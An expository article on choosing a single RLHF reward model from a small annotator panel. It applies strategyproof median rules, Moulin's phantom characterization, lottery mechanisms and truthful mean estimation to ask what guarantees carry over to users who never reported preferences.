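# Choosing one reward model from a small annotator panel: what strategyproof median rules guarantee for users who were not asked

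## The task: a few annotators, one reward model, many users

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators pick the better output from each pair they are shown. A developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives any output a numerical score, and then trains the system to produce outputs that score highly. There are usually tens or hundreds of annotators, while the system can have hundreds of millions of users, hardly any of whom have compared outputs.

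Facility location theory studies the similar problem of where to put one facility, such as a bus stop, when the people who will use it want it in different places and may lie about where. Its best-known answer is to take the median of the places they name. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and researchers have proved limits on how much worse its result can be than the best one, assuming that everyone affected names a place.

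### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons, then trained the language model to get high scores from it.

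The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, it puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible.

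A risky medical question might have two candidate answers. Answer A gives general cautions and refers the person to a pharmacist, while answer B gives the specifics. Three of five annotators prefer A. If the two scores can take any value, the best fit predicts a preference for A with probability 0.6, the observed share, so A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If four of the five preferred A, the difference would be about 1.39.

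We can't tell from the figure of 0.41 why the panel split. Five people who each lean slightly towards A, choosing it six times in ten, produce the same number as three who firmly want caution and two who firmly want the specifics. Averaging is a sensible way to recover the first group's shared view from the noise around it, but the second group has no shared view to recover. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that once annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to aggregating preferences, much as a voting rule does, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way.

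Training on the score then widens the split. In the standard formulation, the trained system gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(β × score), where β sets how hard the developer optimises. If A and B start out equally likely, the odds of A over B at β = 1 are 3 to 2, the same as the split on the panel. At β = 10 they are about 58 to 1, and the two annotators who wanted the specifics would see their answer less than 2% of the time. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the same 60/40 split, between people who like direct responses and people who like caveats, and adds that someone in the minority on several such matters gets a poor fit on all of them.

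Splits of this kind are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgments behind two preference datasets and found that annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. It traced most of the disagreements it sampled to differences of taste or ambiguous prompts, and fewer to mistakes. Length was the most frequent cause. Only about one disagreement in twenty involved the choice between complying and refusing, so the medical example used here is a rarer but weightier kind of dispute. The paper also found that Bradley-Terry reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. Real reward models, which must score every prompt with one set of parameters, evidently represent a split less faithfully than the 0.41 above would suggest.

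A developer could try to avoid the problem by training several models, or one for each user, and the position paper recommends personalisation. That may well be enough for questions of style, but it works less well for refusals, because some people have preferences about what other people can see. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, calls such preferences "nosy" and gives the example of wanting nobody to be shown bomb-making instructions. If an annotator thinks nobody should receive a certain dosage, a setting that hides it only from that annotator does not satisfy them. In any case, a developer who trains a single reward model has to choose one position for it.

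### Panel, users and developer

The panel is the group of people whose preferences a developer collects. The users are everyone the system serves, and most of them report no preferences. The developer belongs to neither group, but picks the panel, writes its instructions and chooses the rule that turns the panel's answers into one reward model.

The sizes can be very far apart. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week bring health questions to the chatbot, while a network of just over 260 physicians reviews example responses. That is nearly 900,000 weekly users per physician. (The company turns the physicians' feedback into grading criteria, which is a different route from fitting a reward model to comparisons, but the imbalance is the same.)

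Ouyang and colleagues call the contractors whose preferences they collected "clearly not representative" of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers also shaped the data by writing the instructions and answering questions about edge cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose interests can differ from those of their own end users. To save money, most comparisons went to a single contractor, which left few chances to see where the contractors disagreed.

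Theoretical work tends not to address the gap between annotators and users. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study annotators who misreport to steer the trained system, and propose a rule based on medians. They assume that the annotators represent the population the developer wants to align to, and they measure success by the annotators' average welfare. This is a reasonable way to isolate the problem of lying, but it leaves open whether a guarantee proved for the panel also holds for the users, which is the question here.

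### Five annotators on one scale

Suppose the developer must decide how fully a system should answer risky medical questions, on a scale from 0 (always refuse) to 100 (always answer fully). Each position stands for one possible reward model, which scores answers at that position highest. Five annotators report their ideal positions as 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. The mean is 44 and the median, the middle report, is 30.

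An annotator's *peak* is the outcome they like best. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the outcomes can be put in a single order, shared by everyone, so that on each side of a person's peak, they like outcomes less the further those outcomes are from it. For example, an annotator with a peak at 70 prefers 60 to 40, and 80 to 95. Single-peakedness doesn't determine how they rank 60 against 85, because those outcomes are on opposite sides of the peak.

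If the developer uses the mean, the annotator at 70 can gain by lying, because a report of 100 moves the result from 44 to 50, which is closer to 70. Others can do the same. If all five exaggerate as far as the scale allows, the reports become 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the mean is 40. No annotator can then bring the mean closer to their true position by changing their own report, and the developer has learned only which side of 40 each of them is on.

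If the annotator at 70 tells the same lie under the median rule, the reports become 10, 20, 30, 90 and 100, and the middle one is still 30. Any report of 30 or more from this annotator leaves the result at 30. A report below 30 moves the result further from 70, to 25 for a report of 25 and as low as 20 for a report of 0. The same argument applies to the annotators below the median, and the annotator at 30 already has the ideal result. None of this depends on what the others report or whether they are honest. The median is therefore *strategyproof*, which means that no person can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report.

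In practice, annotators would usually compare answers, and the developer would infer their peaks from these choices rather than ask for a number. An annotator whose peak is 70 could still lie by choosing as someone with a peak of 100 would.

In this theory, an outcome is worse for a person the farther it is from their peak. The *social cost* is the sum of everyone's distances from the outcome (or their average, which ranks outcomes the same way). The *maximum cost* is the largest of those distances. Both use people's true peaks, whatever they reported.

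| Outcome | Rule that picks it | Social cost | Maximum cost | Can a lie pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Median | 130 | 60 | No |
| 44 | Mean | 144 | 46 | Yes |
| 50 | Midpoint of lowest and highest | 150 | 40 | Yes |

Social cost is lowest at 30, because moving one point in either direction gets closer to two annotators and further from three. The maximum cost is lowest at the midpoint, 50, where it is 40. But an annotator can gain by lying under the midpoint rule, as under the mean. The annotator at 90 can report 100 and move the midpoint from 50 to 55.

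On these five peaks, the median's maximum cost is 60 and the lowest possible is 40, a ratio of 1.5. A rule's *approximation ratio* is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible sets of peaks. For the maximum cost, the median's approximation ratio is 2. Four annotators at 0 and one at 100 are enough to reach it, because the median is 100 points from the last annotator, while the midpoint is 50 points from everyone. For the social cost, the median's approximation ratio is 1, which means it always picks an outcome with the lowest possible social cost.

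### The street and its assumptions

These definitions come from the problem of placing a facility on a street. Put five residents at house numbers 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, let each want the bus stop as near as possible, and every figure above carries over. Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, a survey, note that the same model covers choices with no geography in them, such as the temperature of a classroom. It has attracted decades of work, including Hervé Moulin's theorem identifying all the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences, so a developer who can treat a reward model as a point on a street inherits a good deal. The treatment rests on these assumptions:

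- **One dimension.** Everyone agrees on the order of the houses. The scale from refusal to full answer looks just as orderly, but an annotator might think a vague half-answer about a dosage more dangerous than either a refusal or a complete answer. That person's preferences are not single-peaked on this scale, and the argument that lying to the median never pays does not cover them. Most reward models also weigh many features of an answer at once. The shape of the space matters a great deal: Chan and colleagues report that if the street is bent into a circle, the social-cost ratio of every deterministic strategyproof rule grows at least in proportion to the number of people.

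- **Distance as cost.** A walk of 400 metres is twice a walk of 200, for every resident and in both directions. On the refusal scale, 40 points too cautious would have to be exactly as bad as 40 points too permissive, and equally bad for everyone. The median is strategyproof without this assumption, since single-peakedness is enough. The social cost, the maximum cost and the ratios all need it, and comparisons alone may not be able to supply it. As Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations can produce identical comparison data while differing in how strongly people feel, and so in how much total welfare each answer brings.

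- **Everyone reports.** The residents who name a house number are the same people who later walk to the stop. The social cost adds up the distances of exactly those whose peaks went into the median.

A less obvious assumption is that each person has a stable peak. Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt this. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 186 physicians' judgments of whether AI answers to health questions met set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, so there was little sign that some were consistently strict and others consistently lenient. People may well hold steadier views on how much a system should disclose, which is a different task from judging an answer against a criterion. Still, a developer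 should check that an annotator's peak is stable before treating "the annotator at 70" as a fixed point.

The assumption that fails most plainly for a reward model is that everyone reports. The median is still strategyproof, because the incentive to lie depends only on the panel's reports, and users who report nothing have nothing to falsify. But the panel's guarantees about distance from people's peaks don't carry over to users. Suppose that 40% of users have their peak at 20 and 60% at 80. The panel's median of 30 is on average 34 points from users' peaks, while the best position, 80, is 24 points away. The ratio is about 1.4, although for the panel it is exactly 1. If every user's peak were at 80, the best position would be at distance zero and the median would be 50 points away, so the ratio would have no finite value. The panel's five reports are the same in both cases, so any bound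 for users has to come from something else the developer knows, such as how the annotators came to be on the panel.

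## Choosing a rule when everyone affected reports

Suppose for now that the five annotators are the system's only users. More generally, n people each report a peak, and the outcome affects only those n people. Theorists have largely settled this case for outcomes on a line. Given two mild conditions, they know every deterministic strategyproof rule and how close such rules can come to the lowest social cost and the lowest maximum cost.

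### Why the median works

The previous example showed that no single annotator gains by lying when the rule picks the median. A short counting argument proves this for any odd n, and also covers groups who coordinate their lies.

Let m be the median of the true peaks, and suppose that a group lies and moves the median up to m′. More than half of the true peaks are at or below m, and more than half of the new reports are at or above m′. These majorities must overlap, so at least one person has a peak at or below m but reported m′ or higher. That person lied and is worse off, because m′ is further above their peak than m. The same argument in reverse covers a move downwards. So no group can lie in a way that benefits all of its members, a property called *group strategyproofness*. Ordinary strategyproofness is the case where the group has one member.

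Side payments can defeat this protection. If the annotators at 70 and 90 pay the annotator at 30 to report 70, the median moves from 30 to 70. Each payer gains 40 points, and the annotator who lied loses 40 but receives the payment. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, justify the definition by arguing that, where people can't pay each other, someone who doesn't gain has no reason to join the group.

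The median also minimises social cost. We can pair the lowest peak with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on, which leaves only the median peak unpaired. For any outcome, the distances to the two peaks in a pair add up to at least the gap between them, and to exactly that gap if the outcome lies between them. The median lies between the peaks in every pair and is itself the unpaired peak, so no outcome can have a lower total distance. For the five annotators, the pairs are 10 with 90 and 20 with 70, and the gaps of 80 and 50 add up to the social cost of 130 found earlier. The median's approximation ratio is therefore 1, so a developer who cares only about social cost can require a strategyproof rule without increasing that cost.

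### Moulin's theorem and phantoms

Many other rules are strategyproof, such as always choosing the lowest report, or ignoring the reports and choosing 50. Moulin's theorem identifies all the strategyproof rules that are also anonymous and efficient. A rule is *anonymous* if swapping two people's reports never changes the outcome. It is *efficient* if it never chooses an outcome when everyone would prefer some other one. With single-peaked preferences on a line, efficiency means that the outcome always lies between the lowest and the highest report.

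Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that a rule is strategyproof, anonymous and efficient exactly when it has the form

outcome = median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the reports and a₁ to aₙ₋₁ are numbers that the designer sets before anyone reports. Later writers called these numbers *phantoms*, because they act like the peaks of extra voters who never change their minds. Such a rule is a *generalized median*.

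With five annotators there are four phantoms, and the outcome is the fifth lowest of nine numbers. The phantoms have these effects on the reports 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90:

| Phantoms | Outcome | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 | Picks the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | Picks the lowest report |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 70 | Picks the fourth-lowest report |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 | Stays at 50 unless all reports are on one side of it |
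| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | Mixes reports with fixed values |

A phantom at one end of the scale cancels out a report from the other end. To get the j-th lowest report, the designer puts n − j phantoms at the bottom and j − 1 at the top. Phantoms inside the scale can themselves be the outcome. With five annotators, four phantoms at 50 make 50 the default, and any one annotator can keep the outcome there by reporting 50. The outcome moves above 50 only if all five report more than 50, and it then equals the lowest report.

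In one part of the proof, Nath recovers the phantoms from any rule that has the three properties (*Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, lecture slides). Let y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄ be the rule's outcomes when one, two, three and four of the five people report 100 and the rest report 0. (For the ordinary median, these are 0, 0, 100 and 100, as in the table.) Strategyproofness implies that these outcomes never decrease as more people report 100.

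Suppose three people have true peaks at or below y₂ and two have peaks at or above it. If the three report 0 and the two report 100, the outcome is y₂ by definition. Let b be the outcome when one of the three reports their true peak, p, instead of 0.

- If b were below y₂, someone whose peak really was 0 would gain by reporting p.
- If b were above y₂, someone whose peak was p would gain by reporting 0.

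So b equals y₂. The same reasoning applies as each of the others switches to reporting their true peak, so the outcome for the true peaks is also y₂. This is the median of the nine numbers, because three peaks and y₁ lie on one side of it, and two peaks, y₃ and y₄ lie on the other. When the median of the nine is somebody's peak, the proof is longer and also uses efficiency.

Moulin considered only rules based on people's peaks. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) showed that this restriction is unnecessary, because every strategyproof and efficient rule depends only on the peaks. This limits how a developer can use comparison data. Further questions might reveal that the annotator at 70 prefers 85 to 60, but a rule that used the answer would either give someone a reason to lie or sometimes choose an outcome when everyone prefers a different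 one.

The theorem also rules out every kind of averaging, including the mean, the midpoint, and a mean that first discards the highest and lowest reports. The designer can choose only n − 1 numbers, and the annotators have no say in them. These numbers can express a policy, such as a bias towards caution, and they also have statistical uses.

A developer who doesn't require efficiency can use two more phantoms, for a total of n + 1. *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) states this version of the theorem and notes that it covers people whose dissatisfaction is simply their distance from the outcome. The extra phantoms let the developer set hard limits. To keep the outcome between 20 and 60 whatever the annotators want, it can put three phantoms at 20 and three at 60. The outcome is then the ordinary median, or the nearest limit if the median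 falls outside that range. The developer can therefore enforce a fixed safety policy without giving annotators a reason to misreport.

Giving up anonymity allows far more rules. Weymark describes them with one parameter for each subset of annotators, which makes 32 parameters for five annotators. These rules include dictatorship, in which one annotator's peak is always the outcome. Weymark also notes that every strategyproof rule is group strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, so a developer doesn't need to check these rules separately for collusion.

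### An even number of reports

If the annotator at 90 leaves, the reports are 10, 20, 30 and 70. Any outcome from 20 to 30 has the lowest possible social cost, 70. Many statistics packages would average the two middle reports and return 25. The annotator at 30 can then report 40, which raises that average to exactly 30.

Only the two people in the middle can gain by misreporting, and neither can gain more than half the gap between their peaks. Two simple methods avoid the problem. Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2014), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, pick one of the two middle reports by a convention fixed in advance. A developer can instead use phantoms, placing the three that four reports need at 0, 25 and 100. The outcome for these reports is still 25, but it is now a fixed phantom, so the annotator at 30 can't move it by reporting 40. Both methods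 keep the social-cost ratio at 1.

### Protecting the worst-off person

The midpoint of the lowest and highest peaks minimizes the largest distance between the outcome and anyone's peak, but the earlier example showed that people can manipulate it. Economists often use payments to solve this kind of problem, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that payments would work here too. Each person would pay the distance between the midpoint with their report and the midpoint without it.

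Without the annotator at 90, the midpoint would be 40. An honest report moves it to 50, so this annotator ends up 40 points from the outcome and pays 10, for a total of 50. A report of 100 would move the midpoint to 55, for a distance of 35 and a payment of 15, so the total would still be 50 and the annotator would gain nothing by lying. In general, the distance plus the payment can't be less than the distance from a person's peak to the midpoint without their report, and an honest report always achieves that minimum.

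Developers already pay their annotators, so using payments is conceivable for reward models. But the developer would have to know how much money each annotator would accept for being one point further from their preferred position, and that amount could vary a lot between annotators. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had in mind settings where payments are unethical, illegal or impractical, such as political decisions and organ donation. They proposed using a strategyproof rule that misses the optimum and measuring how far it misses in the worst case. They named this programme *approximate mechanism design without money*, and most later work on strategyproof facility location follows it.

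The median's ratio of 2 for maximum cost has a short proof. Let L be the distance between the lowest and highest peaks. The median lies between them, so nobody is more than L from it. Every outcome is at least L/2 from one of the two extremes, so the lowest possible maximum cost is L/2. The median's maximum cost is therefore at most twice the optimum. The earlier example with four annotators at 0 and one at 100 reaches that limit.

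No deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio. To prove this, Procaccia and Tennenholtz start with two people and assume that such a rule exists.

1. The two people report 0 and 100. Call the outcome c, and suppose it is 50 or more. (If it is less, the mirror image of the argument applies.)
2. Now let the second person's true peak be c instead of 100. If both are honest, the best outcome is c/2, with a maximum cost of c/2. A ratio below 2 requires a maximum cost below c, so the outcome must lie strictly between 0 and c.
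3. The second person can do better by reporting 100, because the outcome is then c, exactly their peak. So the rule isn't strategyproof after all.

With more than two people, the others can all sit at 50 throughout and the argument still works.

A ratio of 2 is a weak reason to choose the median. The proof of the upper bound used only the median's position between the extremes, so it applies equally to the lowest report, to a dictatorship, and to every generalized median with n − 1 phantoms. A developer can't use the ratio to choose among these rules, and it misses differences that might matter. On the scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary median can leave someone 100 points from the outcome. With four phantoms at 50, none of the five annotators is ever more than 50 points away, because the outcome is either 50 or, if all the reports are on one side of 50, the report nearest to it. This rule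 still has a ratio of 2, since its worst cases occur when people's peaks are close together. But it does much worse than the median on social cost. If four people are at 0 and one is at 50, the outcome is 50 and the social cost is 200, whereas the median is 0, with a social cost of 50.

### The Left-Right-Middle lottery

A rule that involves chance can do better. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's Left-Right-Middle lottery picks the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and the midpoint of the two with probability 1/2. For the five annotators:

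| Outcome | Probability | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/4 | 80 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 40 |
| 90 | 1/4 | 80 |

The expected maximum cost is 20 + 20 + 20 = 60, which is 1.5 times the optimum of 40. The ratio is exactly 1.5 whenever the reports are not all the same, because the maximum cost is L half of the time and L/2 the other half. On these five reports, the median's maximum cost is also 60. The lottery improves on the median in the median's bad cases, such as four annotators at 0 and one at 100, where the lottery's expected maximum cost is 75 and the median's is 100.

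No annotator can gain by lying. If the annotator at 90 reports 100, the midpoint moves 5 points closer to 90. The rule chooses the midpoint with probability 1/2, so this cuts the expected distance by 2.5 points. But the highest report, chosen with probability 1/4, is now 10 points away from 90, which adds 2.5 points, so the expected distance stays at 40. Reporting 80 would raise it to 45. Similar calculations show that the other annotators can't gain either.

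Procaccia and Tennenholtz also proved that no strategyproof lottery has a ratio below 3/2. If two people have peaks at 40 and 60, the outcome's distances from the two peaks add up to at least 20, so at least one person, say the one at 60, has an expected distance of 10 or more. If that person reported 80 instead, strategyproofness implies that the outcome would still be at least 10 points from 60 on average. If the peaks really are 40 and 80, the optimal outcome is the midpoint, 60, with a maximum cost of 20, and each point by which the outcome misses 60 adds a point to the maximum cost. The expected maximum cost is therefore at least 30, or 1.5 times the optimum.

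A developer should be cautious about using this lottery to choose a single reward model. Half of the time, it would choose the position of the annotator at one end and leave the annotator at the other end 80 points away. Its social cost is also higher, averaging 175 compared with 130 for the median. The lottery is easier to justify if fairness is judged before the draw, because each annotator's expected distance is then at most 40, the same as the worst-off annotator's distance under the midpoint.

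The lottery also needs a stronger assumption about preferences than the median does. The median is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, but in the lottery, the gains and losses from exaggerating balance only if an annotator's dissatisfaction is exactly proportional to distance. Suppose instead that the dissatisfaction of the annotator at 90 is the square of the distance. Their expected dissatisfaction is 2,400 if they report honestly and 2,237.5 if they report 100, so they do better by exaggerating.

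Even with costs proportional to distance, the improvement to 3/2 depends on the shape of the space. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) studies trees, networks that branch but have no loops. On trees, a version of the median is still strategyproof and minimises social cost. For maximum cost, however, the paper constructs trees on which no strategyproof lottery achieves a ratio much below 2.

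### Between the sum and the maximum

A developer may want to give extra weight to people who are far from the outcome without looking only at the worst-off. The *L_p norm* of the costs does this. If d₁ to dₙ are the people's distances from the outcome, it is

(d₁ᵖ + … + dₙᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

At p = 1 the norm is the social cost. Larger values of p put more weight on large distances, and as p grows without limit the norm approaches the maximum cost. The mean minimizes the norm at p = 2.

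Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the median has a ratio of 2^(1 − 1/p), and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can do better. The ratio is 1 at p = 1, about 1.41 at p = 2 and about 1.59 at p = 3, and it approaches 2 as p grows.

The pairs used for social cost also prove the upper bound. Suppose the peaks in a pair are a distance g apart. The median lies between them, so its distances to the two peaks add up to g, and the sum of their p-th powers is at most gᵖ. For any outcome, the two distances add up to at least g, so the sum of their p-th powers is at least 2 × (g/2)ᵖ, reached when both equal g/2. The ratio is therefore at most 2^(p − 1) for every pair, and so for the total. Taking the p-th root gives 2^(1 − 1/p). The lower bound uses the same argument as the proof for maximum cost. With two people, a rule with a better ratio would always have to choose a point strictly between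 their reports, and someone whose peak was at that point could exaggerate to get it.

For the five annotators, the median's norm at p = 2 is about 75.5 and the mean's is about 68.7. The ratio is 1.10, below the worst-case bound of 1.41. That bound would be 2 if the norm were defined without the final root, so bounds from different papers are directly comparable only if they treat the root the same way.

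Lotteries help less than you might expect from the result for maximum cost. Feigenbaum and colleagues report that Feldman and Wilf found a strategyproof lottery with a ratio of about 1.21 at p = 2. But for whole numbers p above 2, Feigenbaum's group proved that a large family of lotteries can't beat the median's ratio once the number of people is large. The family contains all strategyproof lotteries that choose between people's reports, order statistics (such as the lowest report) and the optimal point, with probabilities that don't depend on what people report. It included every lottery that researchers had proposed up to then.

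### When the objective leaves people out

All of these ratios count the costs of exactly the people who report. Deligkas and colleagues examined what happens if everyone still reports but the objective ignores the z people furthest from the outcome. The median's ratio for social cost gets worse, becoming n/(n − 2z) when n is even and (n − 1)/(n − 2z + 1) when n is odd, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. If z is at least half of n, no such rule has a finite ratio.

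Suppose five people are at 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, and the objective ignores the two furthest from the outcome. The median is 50, and the three people who count are at distances 0, 50 and 50, for a total of 100. An outcome of 0 would have a total of only 50, because the objective would ignore the two people at 100. The median is still 50 because it doesn't depend on whom the objective counts. So even when a developer knows everyone's true peak, changing whose distances count can double the ratio.

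The table gives the ratios for an objective that counts all n people. Every rule in the table needs all n people to report their peaks honestly, and some rules need more than that.

| Rule | Objective | Approximation ratio | What the rule must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Social cost | 1 | Everyone's peak; only the order matters |
| Median | Maximum cost | 2, the best for a deterministic strategyproof rule | The same |
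| Median | L_p norm | 2^(1 − 1/p), the best for a deterministic strategyproof rule | The same |
| Lowest report | Social cost | n − 1 | Everyone's peak, to identify the lowest |
| Lowest report | Maximum cost | 2 | The same |
| Left-Right-Middle lottery | Expected maximum cost | 3/2, the best for a strategyproof lottery | The lowest and highest peaks, on a scale where distance measures cost |
| Midpoint (not strategyproof) | Maximum cost | 1 if everyone is honest | The lowest and highest peaks, on a scale where distance measures cost |

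## Setting the target: the users' median or their mean

The median minimises people's total distance from the outcome, but a developer may have reasons to minimise something else, and the mean is the right choice for some common objectives. When users' peaks are skewed towards one end of the scale, their mean and median differ. A larger panel doesn't remove this difference, so the developer has to decide which of the two to estimate from the panel's reports.

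### What each target minimises

In an earlier example, 40% of users had a peak at 20 and 60% had a peak at 80. The median peak is 80 and the mean is 56.

| Outcome | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (median) | 24 | 1,440 |
| 56 (mean) | 28.8 | 864 |

The median is better if a user's dissatisfaction is proportional to distance. The mean is better if dissatisfaction is the square of distance, so that being 60 points away is nine times as bad as being 20 points away. This holds for any set of peaks, because for every outcome y

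average of (peak − y)² = variance of the peaks + (y − mean)².

The outcome does not affect the variance, so users' average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly the squared distance between the outcome and the mean. In the table, the median is 24 points from the mean, so choosing it raises the average loss by 24² = 576, from 864 to 1,440.

Average reward also depends on a mean, but of users' weights rather than their peaks. Suppose an answer's level of detail ranges from −1 (a refusal) to 1 (a full answer), and each user's reward is that level multiplied by a personal weight. If 60% of users have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of 4, the mean weight is 1, so full answers earn the highest average reward. The median weight is −1, so a system that maximised reward using that weight would always refuse.

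Kleine Buening and colleagues measure success by average reward, but their rule takes medians of the annotators' weights. They connect the two with a lemma that a panel's median approaches its mean as the panel grows, provided extreme weights are rare enough in the population. The lemma holds for symmetric populations but not for skewed ones. With weights of −1 and 4 in the proportions above, the median of a large random panel settles at −1 and the mean at 1. Their result that the rule approaches the best policy therefore also requires the population's median and mean to be equal.

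Choosing a target partly means deciding how much a minority's strength of feeling should count. If the 40% at 20 moved to 0, the median would stay at 80 and the mean would fall from 56 to 48. A developer who thinks large mismatches do disproportionate harm, for example when a system refuses someone who urgently needs a dosage, has a reason to aim for the mean. One who wants the majority's side of the scale to prevail should aim for the median. Generalized medians are strategyproof in either case because they require only single-peaked preferences, which a person has even when their dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal point.

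### Estimating a mean from people who might lie

Annotators can manipulate the panel's mean, the obvious estimate of the users' mean. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) asks which strategyproof rule best estimates a population's mean. In its model, each of n people has a peak drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and wants the estimate to be as close as possible to that peak. The designer wants the estimate to be close to the distribution's mean, and judges a rule by its mean squared error, the average of (estimate − mean)² over random panels.

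This model suits a developer with unobserved users better than the worst-case ratios, because its target is a property of the whole population. If the panel is a random sample of users and each user's dissatisfaction is squared distance, the mean squared error is also the amount by which the users' expected average loss exceeds the minimum. By Moulin's theorem, the candidates are the generalized medians, so the designer only has to choose where to put the phantoms.

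When users' peaks are distributed symmetrically, their mean and median are equal, and the panel's median is a reasonable estimate of both. If the peaks are normally distributed and the panel is large, the mean squared error of the panel's median is about π/2 (1.57) times that of its mean, so a developer would need about 57% more annotators to get the same accuracy from the median.

The median isn't always the best strategyproof rule even here. When the number of reports is even, the designer can add one phantom at any finite value, or always pick the lower (or always the upper) of the two middle reports. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that adding the phantom gives an error no higher than the alternative for any symmetric distribution, and strictly lower if the distribution has positive density everywhere. The designer can choose the phantom's value without knowing anything about the distribution.

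To prove this, suppose the true mean is at or above the phantom, α. The new rule then differs from the lower-middle report only when that report is below α. When it differs, it returns a higher value that is still at most α, so it is closer to the mean. If the true mean is below α, the same argument applies to the upper-middle report. On a symmetric distribution the two middle reports have equal mean squared errors, so the new rule is at least as good as either. For the four reports 10, 20, 30 and 70, the phantom at 25, used earlier to break the tie, therefore also makes the estimate more accurate on average if users' peaks are distributed symmetrically.

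The advantage comes from a single phantom among n reports, so it matters little on a large panel. It also doesn't extend to several finite phantoms. If the designer puts all of them at 0, the rule has a lower error than the median when the true mean is 0 but a higher one when the true mean is far away. No strategyproof rule has a lower worst-case error than the median when the panel has an odd number of annotators and the designer knows the shape of a symmetric distribution but nothing about its location on an unbounded line.

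### Evenly spaced phantoms

The median does much worse on a bounded scale when the distribution may be skewed. A better rule for this case spaces the phantoms evenly. With five annotators on the scale from 0 to 100, they go at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In order, the reports and phantoms are

10, 20, 20, 30, **40**, 60, 70, 80, 90,

so the outcome is 40. The median of the reports is 30 and their mean is 44.

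The rule comes even closer to the mean when opinion is polarised. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The fifth of the nine numbers is 0.4, which equals the mean of the reports, while their median is 0. In general, if everyone is at one end or the other, the outcome equals the share of people at 1. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) calls this property proportionality and shows that no other anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rule has it. *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location* (2021) derives the same rule by requiring only that it be strategyproof, be proportional and adopt any peak that everyone shares.

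The outcome of 40 for the five annotators matches the mean when all of them exaggerated as far as they could. The two match because, when k of n people want a higher outcome and report 100 while the rest report 0, the mean is 100k/n, which is the position of one of the phantoms. Caragiannis and colleagues justify their focus on truthful rules with a general version of this idea, the *revelation principle*, which says that a designer can replace a rule that rewards lying with one that takes truthful reports and computes the outcome people's best lies would have produced. The developer gets the same outcome and also learns where people's peaks really are.

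To find the worst case for a large panel, let the scale run from 0 to 1. Let F(x) be the share of users with peaks at or below x, and G(x) the share of phantoms at or below x. A large random panel has nearly the same distribution as the users, and there are almost as many phantoms as reports. The median of them all is therefore close to the point x where

F(x) + G(x) = 1.

(Caragiannis and colleagues also deal with jumps in G, which the median has.) At this point, the share of users above the outcome is 1 − F(x), which equals G(x). That leaves a limited range for the users' mean:

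- The mean is lowest if the users above the outcome are only just above it and everyone else is at 0. It is then about x·G(x), so the outcome is too high by x(1 − G(x)).
- The mean is highest if the users above the outcome are at 1 and everyone else is at x. It is then G(x) + x(1 − G(x)), so the outcome is too low by (1 − x)G(x).

The largest possible error is therefore

R(G) = sup max( x(1 − G(x)), (1 − x)G(x) ),

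where "sup" means the highest value over all x from 0 to 1, or the limit that the values approach. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that populations exist which come as close as you like to this error, so the worst-case mean squared error for a large panel is R(G)².

For the median, half of the phantoms are at 0 and half at 1, so G(x) is 1/2 for every x below 1, and x(1 − G(x)) is x/2, which approaches 1/2 as x approaches 1. The worst-case mean squared error is 1/4. A population split almost equally between 0 and 1 produces this error, because the median is at one end and the mean is near the middle.

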